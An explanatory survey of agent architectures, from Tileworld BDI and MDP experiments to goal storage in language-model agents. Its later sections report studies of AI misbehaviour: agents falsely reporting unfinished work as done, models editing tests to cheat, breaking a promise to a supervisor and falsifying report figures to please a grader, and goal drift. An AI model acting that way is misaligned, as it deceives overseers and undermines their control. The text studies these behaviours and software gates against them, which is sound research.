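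Schut and Wooldridge ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps, with planning times of 0, 1, 2 and 4 steps. When planning took no time, the adaptive agent was more effective than the bold and cautious agents at every level of dynamism. The bold agent did better than the cautious one up to a dynamism of about 28, and the cautious one did better above that. The bold agent's lead at lower dynamism is puzzling, because replanning takes a cautious agent no time in this condition. Schut and Wooldridge explain it only by the intuition that a plan is worth keeping in a stable world.

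When planning took four steps, the cautious agent's effectiveness dropped most. The adaptive agent was about as effective as the bold one but made far fewer moves, which is an advantage only if moving uses fuel or has some other drawback. Schut and Wooldridge also gave the adaptive agent the rate at which holes appear, which a robot in an unfamiliar building would have to learn.

The adaptive agent reconsidered sooner when the world changed faster. It also reconsidered sooner when planning took longer, even though each reconsideration then took more time. Schut and Wooldridge's explanation is that more can happen in the world while the agent is planning.

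Researchers are still working on when an agent should reconsider. Van Zee and Icard model Tileworld as an MDP and develop several strategies for controlling the agent's reasoning. The philosopher Cariani argues that principles of reconsideration for artificial agents urgently need more theoretical work. Agents built on language models face a similar choice. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) includes prompts for an agent that never writes a plan and for one that reviews its observations and writes a new plan every K steps. The second agent resembles a cautious agent when K = 1 and becomes bolder as K grows.

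### Plans against policies on two grids

In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent* (2004), Simari and Parsons treated Tileworld as an MDP to try to measure how far BDI agents fall short of optimal behaviour. They published their translation between intentions and policies two years later.

On a grid of n × n cells, the agent has n² possible positions. Each cell either contains a hole or doesn't, so there are 2 to the power n² arrangements of holes. Multiplying the two gives the number of states:

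| Grid | States |
|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 4,608 |
| 4 × 4 | 1,048,576 |
| 5 × 5 | 838,860,800 |
| 6 × 6 | about 2.5 trillion |
| 7 × 7 | about 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 20 × 20 | about 10¹²³ |

Simari and Parsons put the largest grid that could be solved exactly at 4 × 4, or perhaps 5 × 5 on a good computer. They had to approximate solutions for larger grids, using two methods.

One approximation considers only the one, two or three closest holes. With the three closest, the model of a 7 × 7 grid has 962,801 states, slightly fewer than the exact model of a 4 × 4 grid. But an agent that knows only about its closest hole can't tell whether there are others nearby. Suppose it is in the centre of a 7 × 7 grid, with a block of four holes in one corner and a single hole towards the opposite corner. If the nearest hole in the block and the single hole are both two moves away, the agent has to choose at random, although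 the block is clearly better.

Simari and Parsons tried to correct this by giving each hole a "density", which is the sum of the other holes' rewards, each divided by the distance to that hole. With a reward of 1 per hole, the nearest hole in the block has a density of 3.25 and the single hole has 0.85. But adding this information made the agents less effective, and the paper doesn't explain why.

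The other approximation, called the moving window, combines four solved 4 × 4 grids that overlap by one row or column to form a 7 × 7 window centred on the agent. Each grid's policy gives a move, and the agent makes the one with the highest expected utility. The agent can't see more than three cells away.

Martijn Schut built the adaptive BDI agent used in the comparison. It came from work that used an MDP to decide when to reconsider, so it was already a hybrid to some extent. Simari and Parsons ran each agent 20 times at each level of dynamism and published the results as curves, which show the ranking more clearly than the exact margins.

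| Grid | BDI agent's planning time | MDP approximation | More effective agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | several values, including zero | three closest holes, the best of those tested | MDP agent, even when the BDI agent planned in no time |
| 20 × 20 | 2 steps | three closest holes, and the moving window | BDI agent, by a wide margin at low dynamism and hardly at all at extreme dynamism |

The MDP agents did their main computation before the trial began, so this didn't lower their scores, whereas the BDI agent had to pause to plan. But those pauses can't fully explain the 7 × 7 result, because the BDI agent lost even without them. A more likely reason is that it planned for only one hole at a time, while a policy based on three holes can choose a first hole that is close to a second.

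Differences in how far the agents could see probably explain much of the result on the larger grid. The BDI agent saw all 400 cells, but the MDP agents still relied on 7 × 7 models, which cover at most 49. If Simari and Parsons kept Schut's setting of about four holes at a time, an agent with a 7 × 7 view in the middle of the grid would see no holes nearly 60 per cent of the time.

An MDP agent that could see the whole grid was already possible in 2004. A policy that considers only the closest hole on the 20 × 20 grid needs 20⁴ = 160,000 states, far fewer than the exact model of a 4 × 4 grid. Such an agent could head for the nearest hole at every step without pausing to plan. The BDI agents in Schut and Wooldridge's experiments also chose the nearest hole, so this policy might well have matched or beaten them. The comparison shows that exact solutions become impossible very quickly as the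 grid grows, but it is weaker evidence that BDI agents do better on large grids.

### What newer methods might change

Simari and Parsons call their work preliminary and their approximations crude. They expected better solvers to give similar results on small grids but were unsure about large ones. A 2003 technique they cite reduced the number of states by a factor of less than 1,000, which would still leave more than 10¹³ states on a 7 × 7 grid.

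It is hard to tell how far later methods have moved this limit, because researchers test them in different worlds. *Learning Dynamic Abstract Representations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses grids of 64 × 64 and 30 × 30 cells, but both have far fewer states than a 4 × 4 Tileworld, which has a million. On the larger grid, an agent has to reach a corner without falling into a pit. If the pits stay in the same places, the state depends only on the agent's position, so there are 4,096 states. The smaller grid has a taxi and four places to pick up or drop off a passenger. Even if the passenger can be at any of those places or in the taxi, and can want to go to any of them, there are 900 × 5 × 4 = 18,000 states.

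The same work also uses a 300 × 300 box in which the agent chases one ball and avoids another. If the agent and both balls can be anywhere, there are about 7 × 10¹⁴ combinations of their positions, to the nearest unit, which is much closer to the number for the 7 × 7 Tileworld.

A learned policy can work well even when the number of states is huge. The board game Go has more than 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, yet in 2016 AlphaGo, which combined learned policies with search, beat one of the world's best players. An agent trained on the 20 × 20 Tileworld could therefore plausibly beat the BDI agent of 2004. Its designer would have to train it first, however, and might have to retrain it if the scoring changed.

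Tileworld is also a narrow test. *Specification of a test environment and performance measures for perturbation-tolerant cognitive agents* criticises it, along with other test worlds, for having few features that experimenters can easily isolate and measure. Schut and Wooldridge's experiments with it are an even narrower test of motivations, because every hole was worth 10 points and the agent never had to choose between different kinds of goal. Their results concern when to plan and how long to keep a plan, not whether it helps to store motivations separately.

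### A BDI agent that calls a planner

An agent can avoid solving the whole MDP by planning only a few steps ahead from its current situation. The SAM scheduler does this when it searches for the next step of the agent's intentions. In other hybrids, a BDI agent chooses a goal and then calls a planner for partially observable MDPs to decide how to pursue it.

*A BDI Agent Architecture for a POMDP Planner* (Rens, Ferrein and van der Poel, 2009) describes one of the first architectures to combine the two approaches. Its agent has a fixed set of "behaviours", such as finding food and eating, which the paper calls its innate drive. For each behaviour, the designer writes one or more programs that outline what the agent may do, and gives each program its own reward function.

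1. It estimates the value of every program by planning a short way ahead.
2. It picks the best program for each behaviour and stacks these programs in order of value. They are now its intentions.
3. It takes the top program and plans further ahead. The result is a small policy that branches on what the agent observes.
4. It acts on that policy, updating its probabilities for the possible states after each action. When it has finished the program, or finds that it can't continue, it takes the next one from the stack.

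The behaviours serve as motivations because they persist after the agent acts on them and give it a reason to adopt new intentions. They don't have strengths of their own, though. The order of the stack depends on how much reward the agent currently expects from each program.

Rens and colleagues tested the hybrid agent in a 5 × 5 world where it scores points by "eating" fires while obstacles move around. The test began with nine fires and six obstacles, and the planner looked three actions ahead. They compared the hybrid agent with a simpler one that had the same planner but only one program and one reward function, running 40 trials for each rate at which the obstacles moved. They described the hybrid agent's performance as "not that impressive".

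One weakness is that the agent has to work through its whole stack before it deliberates again. It can drop a program that has become impossible, but it can't reconsider one that has become a poor choice. Rens and colleagues planned to add reconsideration later. They also suggest that an agent has little use for managing several goals in such a small world.

*A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching* (Rens and Moodley, 2016) describes AgentSpeak+, a 2015 extension of AgentSpeak that uses a planner more selectively. The programmer marks points in an ordinary plan where the best action depends on circumstances, and the planner chooses the action when the agent reaches one of them. The planner's reward function determines which action is best, but the agent still gets its goals from events and other plans. The reward function therefore takes over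 only part of the role of motivation.

### Desires that grow with neglect

Rens and Meyer (2015), in *Hybrid POMDP-BDI*, went further by giving every goal a desire level that changes over time. The agent pursues the goal with the highest level, and its desire for each goal rises for as long as that goal remains unsatisfied:

D(g) ← D(g) + 1 − σ(g)

Here D(g) is the desire level of goal g, and σ(g) is its satisfaction, from 0 to 1. When the agent is unsure of its state, it averages the satisfaction over the states it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities.

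Rens and Moodley extended the design so that an agent can pursue several intentions at once, "intention" here meaning a goal that it has committed itself to. Each goal also has a fixed weight W(g) for its importance. For goals that are not current intentions, they propose the rule

D(g) ← D(g) + W(g) × (1 − σ(g))

while the desire levels of current intentions stay the same. In their earlier trials, the goals that the agent was already pursuing had often stayed ahead of all the others, so the others never got a turn.

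The planner looks a few actions ahead and maximises the total, over those steps, of

Σ W(g) × σ(g) − cost of the action

where the sum covers only the current intentions. When the agent adopts or drops an intention, it therefore changes what the planner optimises.

For example, suppose the office robot is next to its charger in A. Rooms A and B are untidy, and C and D are tidy. The robot has two goals, to be charged (weight 0.6) and to have tidy rooms (weight 0.4). The satisfaction of the first is the battery level divided by 100, and that of the second is the share of rooms that are tidy. Tidying is the robot's only intention. Its desire level is 3.0, while that of charging is 2.8. The robot has just finished its last policy, and one cycle then goes like this:

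1. The robot updates its beliefs. Its unreliable gauge leaves it equally sure that the battery holds 30 or 50 units, so the satisfaction of charging is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4.
2. It updates its desires. Charging rises to 2.8 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 3.16, and tidying stays at 3.0.
3. It revises its intentions. Charging now has the highest desire level, and the designer has listed it as compatible with tidying, so it becomes a second intention. The robot would drop tidying if its satisfaction had barely risen over the last few steps, but the tidying has been going well.
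4. It makes a new policy and takes the first action. If all actions cost the same, charging and then tidying A scores 0.80 after the first action and 0.90 after the second, for a total of 1.70. Doing the same two things in the opposite order scores 0.54 + 0.90 = 1.44, so the robot charges first.

If charging had not become an intention, only tidying would have counted. Tidying A first would then have scored 0.60 and charging first 0.50, so the robot would have started by tidying.

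In this design, the desire level serves as the motivation strength, and the weight measures how much a motivation matters in general. Rens and Moodley's "goals" are closer to motivations, because the agent has to achieve them repeatedly. The 2015 version also has a separate preference function. A rover could use it to avoid damp ground, which might make its parts rust, without adopting this as a task. This resembles Simon's hungry gentleman, who keeps to his standards of dress while he pursues his dinner.

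The planner never uses the desire levels. Rens and Moodley say that an agent's strong, long-held desire for a snack will bias its actions towards eating. Under their formula, the desire helps the snack become an intention, but after that only the snack's fixed weight affects the planning.

Desire levels also never fall. Once the office robot is fully charged, its desire to charge stops growing but stays at 3.16, above its desire to tidy. The rules drop charging as an intention after a few steps without improvement, then add it back on the next cycle because its desire level is still the highest. The robot can therefore keep "intending" to be charged long after its battery is full, until its desire for another goal exceeds 3.16.

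The planner still needs a lot of computation, so it can't look far ahead. In the 6 × 6 grid that Rens and Moodley used for testing, each step has six combinations of an action and an observation. Looking three actions ahead means considering 6³ = 216 sequences, and looking seven ahead means 279,936. They consider it impractical to look more than about seven actions ahead. To save computation, the agent can store its policies in a library and reuse them in similar situations, although the tests didn't include this. It also finishes each policy before making another, even if its intentions change, which makes it a "bold" agent in this respect.

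On the 6 × 6 grid, the agent had to visit the four corners and collect 12 scattered items. It had 100 actions per trial, and its movements and sensors failed 5 per cent of the time. Rens and Moodley ran 10 trials with each set of weights. With all the weight on collecting, the agent picked up 11 items on average. With the weight split equally between collecting and one corner, it picked up 3.5 items and visited that corner 4.6 times. With equal weights on all five goals, it visited each corner two or three times but picked up only 0.6 items. A fifth of the weight therefore produced about a twentieth of the items, so Rens and Moodley's description of the agent's dedication to its goals as proportional to the weights doesn't fit collecting well.

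In the other test, the agent managed three batteries that lose charge while they are in a pack and regain it outside. It had to keep the pack's total voltage within a set range and also keep the batteries charged. The table shows how often the pack was within range:

| Weight on staying within range | Both goals at once | One goal at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 53.6% |
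| 0.8 | 56.6% | 48.8% |

Pursuing both goals at once helped most when their weights were equal. Raising the weight on staying within range from 0.5 to 0.8 made the agent worse at it, perhaps because it then neglected the charging it would need later, so a designer can't assume that giving a motivation more weight will satisfy it better. Rens and Moodley didn't run an ordinary BDI agent or a planner with a single fixed reward function in either world, so their tests show that the combination works but not that it outperforms either approach alone.

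## Is the goal store what drives behaviour, in programmed agents and in language-model agents?

Rens and Moodley's hybrid agent keeps a desire level for each goal, but its planner never uses those numbers. An entry in a store labelled "goals" or "desires" can therefore have less influence on behaviour than the label suggests. One way to test an entry's influence is to change only that entry and see whether the agent acts differently.

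### What a proof about a BDI agent covers

In a programmed BDI agent, the interpreter determines how changing the stored goals affects behaviour. An AgentSpeak agent considers a plan for a goal only while it holds that goal (Léveillé, 2025, *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)*). If a programmer deletes the office robot's delivery goal, nothing can start the delivery plan. Every action comes from a plan in the library, but some plans respond to new beliefs instead of goals, so not every action needs a goal.

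This makes it possible to check the agent's choices exhaustively. The model checker that Dennis and colleagues use runs the agent's actual code on a Java virtual machine that can return to an earlier choice point and try another branch. Whenever the agent requests sensor readings, the checker tries every combination the agent could receive. It tests the resulting runs against a formula in which B, G and I stand for the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. An intention here is a goal for which the agent has selected a plan.

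For the office robot, a designer might want to prove

□(B battery_low → ¬G rooms_tidy)

that the robot never has the goal of tidying while it believes its battery is low. Suppose a rule makes the robot adopt this goal whenever it is idle and sees litter. One combination of readings is a low battery and litter on the floor, so the checker finds a run that breaks the formula, and the designer adds a battery condition to the rule. The formula still fails, because the robot can adopt the goal with a healthy battery and keep it as the battery runs down. The designer also has to make the robot drop the goal at that point.

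Dennis and colleagues used the example of a robot searching a collapsed building, simplified to a 3 × 3 grid. Its goal is to reach a state in which it can leave the area. They proved that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has been in every square.

This does not prove that the robot physically searches the squares. In the printed program, the robot adds the belief that it is in a square just before it issues the command to move there, so a robot with jammed wheels could satisfy the formula while standing still. To conclude that the robot will find the human, Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions: the robot sees a human exactly when the two share a square, it is always where it believes it is, and the human stays put. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the two might never meet.

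A second robot lifts rubble. Dennis and colleagues proved that once it believes a human is at some position, it will eventually intend to free the human or believe that the human is free. They could not prove that it will ever believe the human is free, because its sensors might never report that the rubble is clear.

The proofs also apply only to the program the checker ran. In *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) propose an agent that notices when one of its actions keeps failing, learns a new description of what the action does, and patches its plans. They assume the patched agent will normally need verifying again, and acknowledge that no method could verify the learning algorithms directly.

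### Where a language-model agent keeps its goal

An agent built on a language model usually runs in a loop controlled by ordinary software, often called a harness. The harness sends the model some text, and the model replies with an answer or a request to use a tool. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text it sends next. The agent's goal can be in the text, in a record that the harness keeps, or in a BDI interpreter that calls the model only when it needs a plan.

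| | Goal in the prompt | Record in outside software | BDI interpreter that calls a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates a goal? | The user or developer | The user, the software or the model, depending on the design | The programmer's rules and plans, and any plan by the model that contains subgoals |
| Who changes or drops it? | The user or developer can edit the text; the model can only stop following it | Whoever has permission to edit the record | The interpreter, under its own rules |
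| What if the model ignores it? | The text stays the same and nothing stops the model | Nothing stops the model unless the software also checks its actions | The goal stays in the store, but the model's plan may not achieve it |

### A goal in the prompt

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested goals of this kind in a stock-trading simulation. Each agent had a goal in its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the text. Agents then faced competing objectives or worked for long periods on a goal that was only a means to the main one. Every agent drifted to some extent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could keep to its goal for up to 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while GPT-4o mini drifted at every length tested. The written goal never changed, so its presence in the text was not enough to determine what the agents did.

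Models have since become better at keeping to their goals. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent agents kept to the goal of maximising a fictional hedge fund's profits even under pressure to abandon it. But when their context included the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often continued to drift instead of returning to it. A model's general ability to prioritise system instructions over other text was a poor predictor of whether it would resist this drift.

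Removing the plan from a language-model agent's prompt has a different effect from deleting a BDI agent's plan. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that uses a language model to fix software faults, across four models and eight variations of the plan in the prompt. Without a plan, the agents kept working but fell back on workflows they had learned in training, which were often incomplete. The standard plan helped them fix more faults, and periodic reminders made them follow it more closely, but a poor plan was worse than none. The plan in the prompt therefore influences the agent's behaviour, but it competes with the workflows learned in training.

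### Showing a record, giving orders and refusing actions

A model can still control the goal record when it is stored outside the prompt. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the harness stores a to-do list and shows it to the model before every turn, but the model writes the list and marks the tasks as completed. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes goal loops that keep an agent working until the agent itself declares the goal complete. In both designs, a model can end a goal by wrongly reporting success.

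Other designs limit this power. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) gives a web-browsing agent a goal field it cannot change and a list of subgoals it can. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a separate manager controls the task record and marks an item completed only when auditors have found evidence for it. The model doing the work cannot change the record just by reporting that it has finished.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured how much difference using a record makes. A simulated user gives the agent a purchasing project with steps such as requesting quotes and selecting a vendor. Over 44 turns, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and changes some prerequisites. The agent must carry out each step once, when the user asks for it and its prerequisites are complete. It may repeat a finished step only if the user explicitly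 orders it to. Some requests are traps. For example, the user may mention a finished step with a new work-order number without ordering the agent to redo it. An episode counts as a success only if the agent makes no mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues compared four versions of the agent on the same episodes:

- Transcript: the model has only the instructions and the conversation.
- Checklist: the model also sees an accurate list showing the status of every step.
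- Directive: software works out which step the user means and tells the model what follows, for example that it should execute the step now or that the step is already done.
- Gate: the model gets the same directive, and the software refuses to record any action on a step that is blocked, cancelled or already done.

The table shows the share of perfect episodes for projects with ten steps, from 128 episodes per version.

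| | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning before each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| Checklist | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| Directive | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| Gate | 98% | 98% | 95% |

An accurate checklist often failed to prevent mistakes. In one trap, the larger model noted that the checklist already showed the step as done, then repeated it. The model completed 70 per cent of episodes perfectly when it kept its own list, which nobody verified, compared with 55 per cent with the accurate checklist. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing down the state of a task affects a model's behaviour more than reading it does.

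These are not the strongest models available. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning, completed all 32 of its episodes perfectly from the transcript alone when told that each step should happen only once. Without that instruction, it completed 16 perfectly. Clear instructions may therefore matter more than a separate record for a capable model.

A high score behind the gate doesn't show that an agent has the goal of completing the project correctly. Zhang and colleagues also tried a trivial program that attempts every step the user mentions and remembers nothing. Behind the gate it scored 99 per cent, or 100 per cent if the gate's record was perfect. The program has no such goal, but it appears to have one because the gate removes its mistakes. The user's requests prompt its actions, and the gate's record determines which of them take effect.

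A gate also depends on the software understanding the request correctly. When another model reworded the user's messages, the software's accuracy at identifying the right step fell from 100 to about 97.6 per cent, or roughly one misread message in a 44-turn episode. This reduced the gate's success rate from 100 to 78 per cent.

The same pattern appeared in two other tests. On the airline part of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark with explicit rules, a gate raised the larger model's success rate from 39 to 54 per cent. PM-Bench requires the agent to recognise from ordinary text when to act on an earlier intention. On this benchmark, a gate that enforced the software's decisions lowered the smaller model's score from 63 to 55 per cent. It blocked about 22 actions per run, 17 of which were correct.

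In 70 of the 86 cases where the gate refused an action by the smaller model, the model's reply to the user still read as if the work had been completed. Telling the model about the refusal in the same turn eliminated these false reports.

### A BDI interpreter that asks a model for plans

*Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents* (Battistini, 2025) keeps the goals in a conventional interpreter. It extends JaKtA, an interpreter for AgentSpeak-style agents, so that a running agent can request new plans from a language model. The programmer can add ordinary-language descriptions to the agent's goals and actions, and the software includes them in the request. The software then converts the model's reply into plans that the interpreter can execute.

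Battistini tested this on a robot that explored a grid and could move in eight directions. Claude Sonnet 4 produced one of the few successful results from prompts without hints, and Gemini 2.5 Flash seldom succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded the plans, and it gave its highest rating to one of its own answers. The tests show that the connection works, but they give little evidence of how well current models would write such plans.

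*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, which combines the two more cautiously. Developers still write its plan library, but in a restricted form of ordinary language.

A model that writes the plans can't delete a goal from the interpreter's store by ignoring it, but it can return a plan that doesn't achieve the goal. Suppose the office robot asks for a plan to deliver a parcel to D, and the model's plan leaves the parcel in C. The robot would detect the failure and try again only if the delivery were a declarative goal. The model's plan can also contain subgoals, so letting a model write plans gives it some power to create goals.

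Earlier proofs also don't cover new plans. If the designer has proved that the robot never tidies with a low battery, and the model then writes a new plan, that plan may contain unchecked tidying actions. The robot would have to wait for another check before using it. Léveillé's tool instead generates plans before the agent runs, covering every combination of facts the agent might be unsure of. A designer could then check the whole library in advance, but the tool needs a complete formal model of the environment.

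Agiollo and Omicini worry that developers will skip the interpreter. They adopt the term "eliminativism" for the view that beliefs, desires and intentions become unnecessary once a learned model produces the behaviour. They argue that leaving these out makes agents harder to engineer, but Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a goal store is of little practical use unless it has some control over the agent's actions.

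### What a task field lacks

Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compare ten older families of architecture with eight general frameworks for language-model agents and 42 more specialised systems. They argue that a task field counts as a BDI commitment only if the software also records why the commitment is still active and which events allow the agent to continue, delegate, suspend or abandon it. A field that contains "deliver the parcel to D" gives the agent a task but doesn't specify whether it should stop if the sender withdraws the parcel, or whether another robot may take over.

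Fan and Lan grade how fully a modern system implements an older mechanism, from 0 for a resemblance in name to 4 for a mechanism that improves with experience. A stored record of an intention gets a 2, or a 3 if an event, such as the sender's withdrawal, automatically makes the software act on the record. The best combinations of BDI and language models reach 3. However, Fan and Lan found none with a reusable life-cycle that both covers all the ways of continuing or ending a commitment and can change how the agent reasons, as MIDCA's meta-level can. A single coder assigned the grades, which Fan and Lan call provisional.

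Some recent designs record more than a task. *Use and Disuse* (2026) has a model maintain a stack of intentions (here, purposes), each with a label, a reason and a completion condition. The condition specifies when the purpose has succeeded and when the model can no longer pursue it, much like CANPLAN2's success and failure conditions. A CANPLAN2 interpreter applies its conditions mechanically, but the model has to follow these as instructions.

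*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes software that links each pending intention to the user's instructions or needs that justify it. If the user reschedules something, the software keeps the original request and attaches the new message, so a later judgement can use both. This preserves the reason for the goal, whereas a CANPLAN2 agent doesn't use that reason after adopting the goal. A language model still has to judge whether the user has withdrawn the request.

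Few researchers have tested whether such records work when plans change. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, reports that studies usually measure whether an agent remembers a task and rarely measure whether a cancelled task stops affecting its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues tested the latter by using cancelled steps.

### Dispositions that no goal field records

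An agent's goal store may contain every goal it was given, while the underlying model also has dispositions that nobody entered there. Training reinforces behaviour that scores well, whatever produces that behaviour. The reward hypothesis is about which goals a designer can express as a reward, and it doesn't imply that a trained agent will adopt the designer's goal.

A model may learn to pursue the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a model that pursues a high score acts the same as one that pursues what its developers intend. Telling a model in the prompt that its grader prefers something else is an unreliable test, since a capable model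 may recognise that it is being tested.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed through further training:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another party prefers the opposite. The other party was the model's users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU law.
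2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described the preferences but never showed a model acting on them.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

If f is a feature of the model's answers, such as a particular way of building lists in Python, the measure is

gap = R(grader wants f, other party doesn't) − R(other party wants f, grader doesn't)

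where R is the rate at which the model's answers have the feature. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late versions, whichever party the grader opposed. The gaps between the other parties changed much less.

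Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Whichever set of documents it was trained on, the late version usually did what the documents said the grader rewards and the opposite of what they said the leadership wants. Its rate of breaking promises was already close to 87 per cent before it was trained on the documents, so they did not teach it to break them.

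Both copies had the same written task, so a goal field containing that task could not explain the difference. A BDI agent can also act differently when its beliefs change, but only if one of its rules or plans depends on the changed belief. A new belief about a grader would have no effect on an office robot whose program never mentions graders. In the late version of o3, this belief affected behaviour because of something that nobody had written as a goal.

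Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose dispositions they knew. They trained three models, one to please the users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On the other three evaluations, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained them on programming tasks. The average gap for one Python feature rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

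The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and it doesn't show how the released o3 behaves. The extra training may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. The measure doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake (a motivation, in the terms used for programmed agents) from one that seeks it as a means to something else (a subgoal).

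### What an outside store can still control

Software can block an action whatever the model's reason for attempting it. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a customer-service agent whose software keeps a ledger of facts from successful look-ups. Before the model can issue a refund or change a reservation, the software checks the request against the ledger and the company's policy. In Højmark and colleagues' promise test, software that blocked the editing tool would have reduced the late version's 87 per cent to zero without changing the model.

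This works when the software has the information to recognise a forbidden action. Højmark and colleagues also tested whether models would falsify figures in a regulatory report, and again the late version's behaviour depended much more on what it believed the grader rewards. The software would need the true figure to block a false one, and a rule about which tools the model may use would not help.

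Checking actions individually can also miss a gradual change of goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift can develop through actions that each look plausible, and trains a separate agent to detect and correct drift as the work proceeds. A gate also can't correct a failure to act. In the 2025 drift experiments, the trading agents drifted more often by failing to sell stocks that didn't fit their goal than by making bad trades.
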